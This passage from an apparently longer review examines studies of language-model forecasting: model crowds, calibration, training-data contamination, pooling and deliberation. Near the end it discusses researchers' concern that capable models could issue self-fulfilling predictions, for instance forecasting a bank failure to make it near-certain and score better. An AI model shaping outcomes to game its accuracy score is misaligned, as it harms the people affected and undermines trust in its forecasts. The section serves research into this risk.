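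The gap between GPT-4 and the crowd was not significant (p = 0.08, or 0.46 after correction), so GPT-4 may have been lucky. In the journal version, the researchers acknowledge they could not show that the crowd outperformed its members. The study compares a model crowd with people, but it provides little evidence for the "wisdom of the silicon crowd" in its title.

Most of the models also forecast without any news beyond the background text in the question. Only three could search the web, and GPT-4 with Bing did no better than GPT-4 without it. When FutureSearch used the prompt in ChatGPT to ask whether Israel and Hamas would make peace by the end of the year, the model did not check whether they already had.

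### A lean towards "yes"

The models' forecasts averaged 57%, with a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and his co-authors compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with a statement whatever it is about. One question was whether NASA would restore communications with the Voyager 1 probe before 2024. The models' median was about 60%, while the human median was close to zero, and NASA did not restore them in time.

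The paper reports a test statistic of 86 for the difference between the average forecast and 50%. That figure appears to come from a test against zero. A test against 50% gives about 11. Even 11 is too high, because the test treats the 1,007 forecasts as independent when they are all on the same 31 questions.

These models usually gave answers above 50%, but it is less clear that they were wrong to do so. If the events had an average chance of 57%, about 18 of the 31 would be expected to happen. In fact 14 did, and a miss that large, about 1.4 standard deviations, happens by chance about one time in six. The researchers asked each question in only one form, and asking it in both directions would test for bias more directly. For example, a model that gave a 60% chance to Bitcoin reaching $40,000 and also 60% to it staying below would be biased towards "yes" whatever the price did.

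If the bias is real, it hurt the models' accuracy only a little. Lowering every forecast by the full 12 points would have reduced their average squared error by about 0.12², or 0.015. The bias may even have helped the model crowd beat the humans on the Supreme Court and Red Sea questions. The model crowd's medians on those questions, 70% and 65%, were among its most common answers overall, so a general tendency to forecast above 50% could have produced both wins.

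The models also tended to give round numbers, as people do. They gave a forecast of exactly 50% on 38 occasions but never 49% or 51%, and two-fifths of all their forecasts were 60%, 65% or 70%.

### Calibration on 31 questions

The researchers calculated the calibration index by grouping forecasts by stated probability, as Wang and colleagues did, but they squared each group's gap between stated probability and actual frequency before averaging. The model crowd's index of 0.041 corresponds to a typical gap of about 20 percentage points (the square root of 0.041). GPT-4 was the most accurate model but ranked sixth of the twelve in calibration, while Falcon-180B had the best calibration and an unremarkable Brier score.

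Schoenegger and his co-authors conclude that most of the models were poorly calibrated and that the crowd was overconfident. They use "overconfident" to mean that the crowd gave events too high a chance, which is the same bias towards "yes". The word more commonly describes forecasts that are too close to 0% or 100%, and in that sense the crowd looks cautious, because its median was always at least 20 percentage points from the outcome.

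The evidence of poor calibration is weak too. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would not get an index of zero on so few questions, because a handful of events with a 60% chance will rarely happen exactly 60% of the time. With K groups and N questions, chance alone produces an expected index of about

K × p(1 − p) / N

where p is a typical forecast. For five groups, 31 questions and forecasts around 60%, this is 5 × 0.24 / 31, or about 0.039. The paper does not state how many groups the crowd's forecasts filled, but if there were about five, its index of 0.041 is close to what perfect calibration would have produced.

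### Showing the models the human forecast

In a second study, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could use human forecasts. Each model answered the same 31 questions three times, now with the longer superforecaster prompt that includes Tetlock's "10 commandments". It gave each forecast as a range, such as 40% to 55%, and the researchers used the midpoint. They then told the model the human median and asked it to revise its range if appropriate, noting that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

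| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | Width of range before | Width of range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 17.8 points | 14.2 points |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 11.7 points | 8.3 points |

The paper reports that both models became significantly more accurate, by 17% and 28%. Their ranges also narrowed when the human median fell inside them. This is reasonable, since agreement from an independent source should make a forecaster more certain.

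The models changed their forecasts more when they started further from the human median. The correlation between the initial distance and the size of the change was 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. These correlations do not show how much of the gap the models closed, because the correlation would be 1 whether a model always closed a tenth of the gap or nine-tenths. The researchers do not report the average size of the change. They also had no control group in which the models reconsidered their answers without new information, so reconsidering alone may account for some of the improvement.

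The models revised their forecasts in the right direction after seeing the human median, but taking the plain average of that median and the model's first forecast worked better. The average scored 0.12, significantly better than either model's revised forecasts. Those scored 0.13 and 0.14 in this comparison, slightly lower than in the main test. The p-values here are probably too small, because the researchers counted three runs of each question as separate observations.

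The paper does not report how accurate the human median was alone, so it is unclear whether adding the models' forecasts improved it. The researchers recorded this median later than in the first study, after people had seen each other's forecasts, and describe it as more accurate. Based on the published scores, averaging it with Claude 2's forecasts could have improved accuracy only if the two typically differed by about 45 points. The typical gap between the human and model crowds in the first study was about 27 points, so the humans alone may have done better than the average of the two.

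The first study offers better evidence that models can add something to a human crowd's forecasts. The preprint's scores for each question imply that averaging the model crowd's forecasts with the human crowd's would have given a Brier score of about 0.18, compared with 0.198 for the models alone and 0.190 for the humans alone. The improvement is far too small to be certain on 31 questions, but it is what one would expect if the two crowds tended to make their largest errors on different questions.

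## What makes a crowd of models better than its members: tests from 2026

The twelve-model crowd of 2023 was more accurate than most of its members but less accurate than the best one, GPT-4. Four studies from 2026 clarify when pooling helps. They examine how often models make the same errors, which models are worth combining, and how much of a model's apparent skill comes from having seen the answers.

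### How often different models make the same errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model forecast 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025, using only the question and its background text. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, and the average of all three was 0.77.

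Three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, according to the formula for the effective number of forecasters (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the upper limit (1/0.77) for an unlimited number of such models.

Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. This contrast is weak because the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, and human errors can be more correlated than that. Economists' errors in forecasting US inflation, for instance, have a correlation of about 0.6.

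Errors measured against yes-or-no outcomes are always partly correlated, so a high error correlation does not necessarily mean that the models share a bias. The three models also had no access to news, so they all missed events after their training. Correlating their errors with those of the Metaculus crowd on the same questions would give a fairer baseline, but Spiro does not report this.

The average errors are better evidence of shared bias. GPT-4o's forecasts were too high by 12 percentage points on average, Claude's by 7 and Gemini's by 14. The twelve-model crowd also leaned towards "yes", but it was tested on only 31 questions.

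Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty. The average correlation was then 0.78. This filter also removes easy questions, which makes the models look worse. With those 154 questions removed, Claude's Brier score rose from 0.161 to 0.212.

### Do AI errors spread to human crowds?

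If many people consult models that make the same errors, the human crowd could start making them too. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 1, 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023 to see whether the crowd had moved towards the models' forecast.

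It had, slightly (a correlation of 0.20). But the crowd and the models could both have been closer to the truth for unrelated reasons, so Spiro fitted a regression that separates the two influences:

shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − old forecast)

Suppose the crowd gave an event 30%, the models give it 70%, and it later happens. The regression predicts a rise of about 3.7 points, of which the models account for only 0.9. Their coefficient is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36), and its 95% interval is −0.027 to 0.073. At the upper end, the models would account for a rise of about 3 points.

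Spiro estimates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so forecasters then could only have consulted earlier models, which may have given different answers. The test also ends too early to detect any influence from the models people have used since.

Spiro also compared biases by topic and found that, before ChatGPT's launch, the human crowd overestimated the chance of events in much the same categories as the models do now (a correlation of 0.87). In technology, both were about 25 points too high. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. However, the correlation is based on only five categories. It fell to −0.28 for questions that resolved after the launch, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

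### Fifteen models and 94 clean questions

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven tested a larger crowd and looked for better ways to combine its forecasts than taking the mean or median. Fifteen models forecast 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten were large models that run on their developers' servers, including GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The other five were small enough to run on a personal computer. None could search for news.

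Of the 254 questions, 94 resolved after September 1, 2025, when every model's stated training cutoff had passed. Douven used these "clean" questions to test the crowd, and the 160 earlier ones to train two programs to combine the fifteen forecasts. The programs were a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and a small neural network, which can also learn more complicated combinations.

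The table gives their results on the clean questions. The last column is the chance that a random event that happened received a higher forecast than a random event that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Brier score | Chance of ranking two events correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 |
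| Median of 15 models | 0.343 | not reported |

Douven emphasizes that both learned methods beat every individual model. But the neural network scored 0.264, so all fifteen models must have done worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The mean did no better than chance at telling which events would happen. Its score implies that it was still confident, since forecasts unrelated to the outcomes score about 0.31 if they are typically 25 percentage points from 50%.

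Most of the learned methods' advantage could therefore come from making the forecasts less extreme. The logistic regression improved on the mean by 0.072, and answering 50% to every question would have improved on it by 0.063. The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, which also fits this explanation. Lowering a forecast from 90% to 60% adds 0.15 to the squared error if the event happens but removes 0.45 if it doesn't, so a method that does this can lose on half the questions and still have a much better average score.

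Douven offers a different explanation, that the logistic regression uses differences between the models' errors. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's own accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its weight (−0.08). With only fifteen models, however, the first correlation is just short of significance at the 5% level.

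Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Negative weights can be sensible when two models share a bias but only one model's forecasts contain useful information, because subtracting the other model's forecasts removes the bias and keeps the information.

Douven also used software to search for a short formula that approximates the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as good as the logistic regression with all fifteen models. But the difference between two forecasts is always between −1 and 1, so this formula can only give probabilities from 27% to 73%. If Gemini's forecast is 80% and Haiku's is 60%, it gives 55%. Its good score therefore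 also comes partly from staying near 50%, and about half of the clean questions were in the data Douven used to find the formula.

The two learned methods ranked the events better than chance, so they probably extracted some information that the mean loses. With 94 questions, the 95% interval for the logistic regression's 0.633 is roughly 0.52 to 0.75.

### What contamination did to the rankings

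Douven's study offers more convincing evidence on contamination. Every model with enough questions on both sides of its training cutoff did better on the questions that resolved before the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 70% of the earlier questions and 44% of the later ones. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 51%, although only 27 questions resolved before its cutoff.

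These differences changed the rankings. On the original set of 208 questions, which mixes earlier and later ones, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second in accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked fourteenth. On the clean questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to ninth and Llama rose to sixth.

| Crowd (mean forecast) | Brier score, original 208 questions | Brier score, 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
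| Ten large models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Small models' score relative to large models' | 35.8% worse | 8.9% worse |

The small models' score hardly changed, while the large models lost most of their lead. The large models generally have later cutoffs, so more of the original questions had resolved before their training ended. Douven checked whether the 46 questions added to the clean set had caused the change. Without them, the gap was 13.4%, far below 35.8%.

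Douven suggests that much of large models' apparent forecasting ability is knowledge of outcomes, which is reasonable for backtests without a strict cutoff. But both crowds did worse than 50% on the clean questions, so the results don't show that small models forecast almost as well as large ones. Without news, a better model may have little to reason about. In Lu's study, where the models had news articles, the differences between them were large.

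### When two weaker models beat a stronger one

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, so that all the models in a group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They then tested whether the most accurate model in each group could be matched by combining any two of the others.

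The best method takes a weighted sum of the forecasts. It learns the weights from half of the questions and is tested on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model.

This result depends on choosing the right pair. A group of 18 models has 136 pairs of weaker models, and Peng and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best one, so some of the winners were probably lucky. They picked the strongest single model in the same way, but from far fewer candidates. The results for all 1,121 pairs are more useful to someone who has to choose a pair in advance.

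| Result | Learned weights | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pair matches or beats the strongest model | 28% | 6% |
| Pair comes within 5% of the strongest model's score | 65% | 31% |
| Pair does at least as well as both its members | 96% | 66% |

Pooling two models therefore usually improves on both, but a simple mean of two weaker models rarely catches the strongest.

The learned weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can raise or lower the combined forecast as well as set how much each model counts. In one group of nine older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large with 0.23. If both models give an event a 60% chance, the combined forecast is about 41%. This pair scored 0.152, against 0.180 for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest single model in the group.

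Weights that add up to less than 1 lower every forecast, which corrects a lean towards "yes". In the five groups where pooling helped most, the best pair's weights totalled 0.66 to 0.79. All five groups consist of models from spring 2025 or earlier.

Another comparison in the study supports this explanation. Peng and colleagues also tried combining forecasts on the log-odds scale, where 50% is zero. In their version of this method, weights can move a forecast towards 50% but never past it, so two forecasts of 60% cannot become 41%. In the group with Claude 3 Opus, the log-odds method succeeded with 2 of the 28 pairs, compared with 27 for the method that could lower all forecasts.

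Peng and colleagues tested whether correcting a single model would work as well as pooling models. They adjusted each weaker model's forecasts for bias and overconfidence, and the best adjusted model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups. It matched the best pair in only 2, so they conclude that pooling adds something beyond correction. That is probably true, but they left the strongest model uncorrected in every comparison. A fairer test would correct all the models first and then check whether any pair of weaker models still beats the strongest one.

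Peng and colleagues assigned questions to the two halves at random, which may also have helped because the weights could reflect how often events happened in the same period as the test. In real use, someone would have to learn the weights from old questions and apply them to new ones.

Adding more models made little difference. Some combination of two models matched the strongest model in 11 groups, compared with 12 groups for three models and 11 each for four and five. In the group with the newest OpenAI models, which included GPT-5.4, no pair of weaker models matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

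### Why Grok 4 was worth more than its accuracy suggests

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested which models a forecaster should use when limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. The candidates were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. All five received the results of a search for relevant information.

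The researchers tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these models with at most three from any one of them. The best division had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They then removed each model in turn and looked for the best division without it. The loss from removing a model is given in points on a logarithmic scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

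| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok was the third most accurate of the five models on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues measured how far the models' forecasts differed, rather than how strongly their errors correlated. The two are closely related here. Both models face the same outcome, so the difference between their forecasts is also the difference between their errors. By the identity for the squared error of a mean forecast, two equally accurate models have a mean forecast with a Brier score of

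their own Brier score − (average squared difference between their forecasts) / 4

For example, if two models each score 0.15 and their forecasts typically differ by 14 points, the average squared difference is about 0.02 and the mean of their forecasts scores 0.145. If their forecasts typically differ by 24 points, the average squared difference is about 0.06 and the mean forecast scores 0.135. Disagreement helps this much only if the model that disagrees is about as accurate as the others, and the five models' scores were within a few points of each other.

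The gains are small. An increase of 1.7 points is less than a forecaster would gain by saying 71% instead of 70% for every event that happens. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, and they give no confidence intervals. They consider the order of the models robust and the exact numbers rough, but without intervals even the order is uncertain, except perhaps for Grok's place at the top.

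They also state that the best team never takes all its forecasts from one model, but no team could have, because each had five forecasts and could take at most three from any one model. The study therefore did not compare five forecasts from the best model with five from different models.

### Resampling, a new persona or a different model

There are now estimates of how much a crowd gains from each of the three ways of producing many forecasts, but they are based on different questions and models.

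| What changes between forecasts | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Ten runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 | Brier score about 7% lower |
| The persona | 2,368 simulated economists on the ECB survey | No measurable gain over runs without a persona |
| The model | Three models on Metaculus questions, with an error correlation of 0.77 | Squared error about 15% lower (expected) |
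| The model | 1,121 pairs from ForecastBench, simple mean | At least as good as both members in 66% of pairs |

The 15% estimate comes from the formula for the error of a mean and assumes that the three models are equally accurate and share no bias. If it is roughly right, using three different models improves a forecast more than running the same one ten times. In their survey, Xu and colleagues likewise find that repeated sampling adds little variety to numerical forecasts, and that changing the input can add more.

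Assigning a persona changes a model's input, but the simulated economists still gave nearly identical forecasts. Personas with strong opinions do produce different numbers, as the simulated households did. By the formula above, that disagreement is useful only if the personas are about equally accurate, and the household study did not test whether they were.

None of these studies compares all three methods on the same questions, but a simple experiment could. One model would forecast each question five times with the same prompt and five times under different personas, and five different models would forecast it once each, all with the same news. Researchers could then compare the error correlations in the three sets.

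### When models discuss their forecasts

Models can also exchange arguments before giving a final forecast. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of different models became more accurate after deliberating, while groups of three copies of the same model did not. In the mixed groups, log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) fell by 0.020 to 0.022, or about 4%. This is like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 59% to 60%. The gain was statistically significant only when all the models in the group had the same information.

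That condition is surprising, because one would expect discussion to help most when each member knows something the others don't. The result suggests that different models draw different conclusions from the same articles and can correct each other's reasoning. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they are less able to catch them.

A model that sees two other forecasts can also improve just by moving towards their average. To show that discussion itself helps, researchers have to compare it with pooling forecasts that the models made separately. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) made this comparison with models from three families. Their four tasks included estimating quantities in images and forecasting sports results against a prediction market. Discussion reduced the group's error more than pooling did,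 and individual models kept the improvement afterwards. Groups made up of copies of one model again gained nothing.

Two studies found the same pattern, so it is fairly credible that deliberation helps only when the models differ. Personas that all run on one model would probably gain little from discussion either, unless they lead the model to reason in different ways.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

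Models without access to news are still far behind human crowds. On Douven's original 208 questions, the mean of the fifteen models scored 0.266, while the final market prices scored 0.098. Traders could react to news until the last moment, so Douven also compared each model with the market price on the date of its training cutoff. GPT-5.4 scored 0.347, while the market price from September 2024 scored 0.204. All fifteen models did worse than the market in this comparison, with scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high.

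The twelve-model crowd, by contrast, scored almost the same as its human crowd. Douven attributes the conflicting results to the type of human crowd, because market traders bet repeatedly and respond to each other, while the tournament study used a single early snapshot of human opinion. The small number of questions in that study may explain just as much of the difference.

When they could search for news, the leading models of late 2026 roughly matched Polymarket's odds in the small test by Wang and colleagues. Earlier systems with search were weaker. According to Spiro, the bots in Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments improved steadily but remained behind its professional forecasters.

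It is less clear how the best systems compare with superforecasters. Aitchison and colleagues write that top systems are "approaching superforecaster-level accuracy", but they cite two studies from 2024. One compared the twelve-model crowd with ordinary tournament participants. The other, as Peng and colleagues describe it, compared a system that searches for news with crowds of competitive forecasters.

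Newer results from ForecastBench do not settle whether models have caught up with superforecasters. The forecasts that Peng and colleagues took from it extend to June 2026, and the strongest models in the newer groups scored between about 0.12 and 0.16. But Hatch's objection applies to these scores, because the superforecasters answered different questions. There is still no test in which models and superforecasters forecast the same questions at the same time.

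It is also not known how much pooling contributes to the performance of the best systems. Xu and colleagues write that combining forecasts brings substantial gains on questions about events, but they give no figure. Developers usually add pooling alongside other improvements. Peng and colleagues describe one such system, the AIA Forecaster of 2025, in which a supervising model reconciles several forecasts of the same event. The system also searches for news and corrects its probabilities statistically, so its overall score does not show how much the pooling contributed.

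Judging by the available figures, pooling seems to matter less than the choice of model. In the tests by Aitchison and colleagues, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, and adding the specially trained model raised the gain to about 2.7 points. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* likewise concludes that the underlying model's ability is probably still the main influence on accuracy.

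## Whether the forecasts are strategic: what the experiments could not detect

The comparisons so far treat each forecast as a statement of belief. Professional forecasters sometimes have reasons to publish a number they don't believe. A bank economist may stay near the consensus to avoid looking foolish, and a central banker may play down a danger to prevent a panic. The strategic content of a forecast is the part that depends on the expected effects of announcing it. The experiments on stories, personas and crowds could not measure this content, and the results that look strategic have simpler explanations.

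### Forecasting to win or to look well informed

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) starts from an honest forecaster who averages the consensus with her own analysis, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. For example, if the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, her analysis points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3%.

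A contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster gives her a reason to forecast a higher number. Many of her rivals will forecast close to the 2% consensus, so if growth turns out to be far from 2%, few others will share the prize. She therefore puts extra weight on her own analysis and announces, say, 3.4%.

Wanting a good reputation can instead lead her to move her forecast towards the consensus. Suppose she expects growth of 3%. The best analysts' private estimates tend to be closest to the truth, so she would like her clients to think that her own analysis had pointed to 3%. If they assume she is honest, they will think so when she forecasts 2.5%, halfway between 3% and the consensus. Clients who realise what she is doing will correct for it. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, forecasts then become less precise but no longer lean towards the consensus.

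Forecasters can publish different numbers even when they all believe the same thing. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show this with a model in which employers value both accuracy and the publicity that comes from being right. Suppose 100 forecasters care only about publicity and agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. If all of them forecast 2%, anyone who switched to 4% would have a 10% chance of getting all the publicity, instead of a 40% chance of getting a hundredth of it. They keep switching until every forecast has the same expected reward, which happens when 40 forecast 2%, 20 each forecast 1% and 3%, and 10 each forecast 0% and 4%.

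Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 forecasts of US growth by 129 firms. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations, which presumably need accurate forecasts for their own planning, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, since independent forecasters may also use more unusual methods.

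### Forecasting to change what happens

A forecaster may also care about what people do after reading the forecast. If a central banker convinces firms that inflation will be low, the firms may raise prices and wages by less, which helps keep inflation low. Ottaviani and Sørensen call forecasters whose reward depends on such decisions "partisan" and leave them out of their analysis. The Republican and Democratic personas in the household experiments are partisan only in the ordinary sense, since their forecasts imitated a group and were not meant to influence anyone. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) later combined partisan motives, reputation and contests in a single framework in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*.

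The remaining kind of strategic forecast is one chosen because announcing it helps make it true. A forecaster who does this only wants to be right and does not care which outcome occurs, unlike the central banker, who wants low inflation. Researchers use the term performative prediction whenever a prediction changes the thing it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the change can make a prediction wrong as well as right.

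Economists argued about this long before language models existed. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces the debate to claims that a correct public prediction is impossible once people react to it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that a correct prediction can exist. Their proofs assume that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example where the reaction is abrupt. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing always keeps cases low. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

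### A forecast that moves its own probability

A simple example shows how the Brier score behaves when a forecast affects the outcome. Let p be the published forecast and q the chance of the event, and suppose that

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

A forecast is self-consistent if the event's chance after the announcement equals the announced chance, which means p = q. Substituting gives p = 0.1 + 0.8p, so 0.2p = 0.1, and the only self-consistent forecast is p = 0.5.

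The expected Brier score is the chance of each outcome times its squared error:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for announcing a number other than the true chance. The second is the unavoidable uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. Replacing q with 0.1 + 0.8p reduces the whole expression to

0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

| Published forecast | Chance of the event | Expected Brier score |
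|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.226 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only forecast that matches the event's probability once published has the worst expected score. Announcing 0% or 100% is wrong by ten percentage points, which adds a penalty of 0.01, but it makes the event much more predictable. The Brier score normally rewards honesty because the forecast cannot affect the outcome, but in this example it can.

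A forecaster that ignores its own influence would end up at 50%. If it announces 30%, the event happens 34% of the time. When it corrects its next forecast to 34%, the frequency rises to about 37%, and the gap to 50% keeps shrinking by a fifth each round. Only a forecaster that compares the consequences of different announcements would find that 0% and 100% score better.

How much a strategic forecast can gain depends heavily on how much the forecast affects the event. Suppose the event's chance is 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, so that raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance by only two. The self-consistent forecast is 30%, with an expected score of 0.210. The best possible expected score is 0.207, from a forecast of about 23%. An ordinary published forecast probably has even less influence, so there is usually almost nothing to gain.

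The example describes an incentive, and a model acts on an incentive only if its training has taught it to, so the example does not imply that a language model would forecast 0% or 100%. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model trained on historical text has never changed that text by predicting it. Its training therefore gives it no reason either to account for the influence of its predictions or to ignore it.

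Training on forecasting questions doesn't change this if the questions have already resolved. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained copies of GPT-OSS-120b on such questions, each with one of five scoring rules as the reward. All five rules reward honest probabilities, but the resulting models forecast differently. The copy trained on the Brier score was the best at telling which events would happen, while the one trained on a logarithmic score was the best calibrated. So even without feedback, the incentive to give honest probabilities did not by itself determine what the models learned.

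### The concern about self-fulfilling predictions

Hubinger and his co-authors worry about much more capable models that do take the influence of their predictions into account. In their example, a model predicts share prices, people trade on its predictions, and the model factors this in. It could predict a fall in the market and cause a sell-off that makes the prediction correct.

They fear that a model searching for accurate predictions would choose predictable futures over good ones. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 50%, and a 99% chance otherwise, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are both self-consistent. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the second about 0.01, so the second scores better even though it makes the bank's failure almost certain. Even depositors who dislike this outcome have a reason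 to withdraw their money once they see the forecast.

One objection is that the models have not been trained to forecast strategically, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists ways this behavior could arise anyway. A model might learn to search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. It might also learn to seek accuracy from historical data, then do the same where its predictions affect outcomes. Both are possible, but the list concerns future systems and is not evidence that current ones do this.

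Another objection is that self-consistent predictions are hard to compute, because the model has to work out how everyone will react to them. Hubinger and colleagues reply that an approximate solution would cause the same problem. They also write that a model could plausibly try to maximize accuracy and that this would be dangerous, but they don't assume models will generally do so.

They propose remedies meant to keep a prediction from affecting the outcome. A researcher could ask what would happen if a random draw had decided that nobody would read the prediction, or ask only about the past. They are pessimistic about the first idea, partly because other AI systems might still guess the unread prediction and act on it.

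A more practical remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. In the Covid example, the forecaster can say there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements stay true whatever officials decide. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through people's decisions and the question names the relevant decision.

### Why the earlier experiments are silent

In the experiments described so far, the forecasts had no realistic way to affect the outcomes. The Oscars had already been awarded when GPT-4 named the winners, and a story about Jerome Powell could not change inflation in 2022. The twelve-model crowd did forecast open questions, but its median forecast was not going to affect outcomes such as the price of Bitcoin.

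This rules out real effects but not strategic content, which depends on the effects a forecaster expects. A model told that it is a bank economist might write as if clients were reading. These experiments could not detect this because they did not ask the same question with different audiences, or with none.

Pooling also hides strategic behavior. In the example of 100 publicity seekers, 60 announce a number other than the one they consider most likely, yet the mean and median are both 2%. A panel's median can therefore be the same as if everyone had reported honestly, even when most members did not. The studies of the US and euro-area surveys measured accuracy mainly with panel medians.

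Few of the studies analysed the models' written explanations, which might have shown whether the models considered an audience. The explanations would still have been imperfect evidence, as a later market experiment with GPT-3.5 illustrates.

A model can also reproduce strategic forecasts without any strategy of its own. If bank economists always shade their forecasts towards the consensus and a model learns from their reports, it will probably shade too under a bank-economist persona, for the same reason that it uses their vocabulary. The US survey hides its members' names, which should reduce such shading, but Ottaviani and Sørensen quote earlier researchers who believed that members submit the same forecasts they sell to clients. If so, any shading in those forecasts would also reach the survey medians given to the simulated panel.

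### Simpler reasons for cautious or low forecasts

A forecast close to the consensus is weak evidence that the forecaster cares about her reputation, because honest forecasts are also close to it. In the first example, the honest forecaster moved from 4% to 3% because the consensus contains information. If the consensus and her analysis are always equally reliable, her honest forecasts have half the variance of actual growth. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that people often mistake this for herding.

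They suggest looking at errors instead. The errors in honest forecasts are unrelated to the forecasts. In a contest, the highest forecasts tend to be too high, and when forecasters shade towards the consensus, the highest forecasts tend to be too low. But this test cannot reveal a language model's motive either, because a merely overconfident model also gives high forecasts that are too high.

Language models have further reasons to agree with a consensus. The simulated economists had past medians in their prompts, which gave them a number to start from. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models shown betting-market prices mostly stayed close to them, and rarely gave near-certain forecasts even when the market did. A model may also agree with an expert opinion it has not been shown. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models read analysts' reports and gave their own investment ratings. When the analyst's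 rating was removed, the proprietary models' average agreement scores were still in the mid-80s to low 90s. Showing the rating raised agreement for nearly all models, to above 90% for many. Most of the agreement therefore came from reading the same arguments, which usually make the analyst's opinion obvious.

The low inflation figures from the Powell character are just as ambiguous. A real central banker might want to play down inflation, but he would gain little by understating past figures that listeners could look up. The model was also trained on text written before most of the price surge, which is enough to explain the low figures.

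### Herding and audiences in recent experiments

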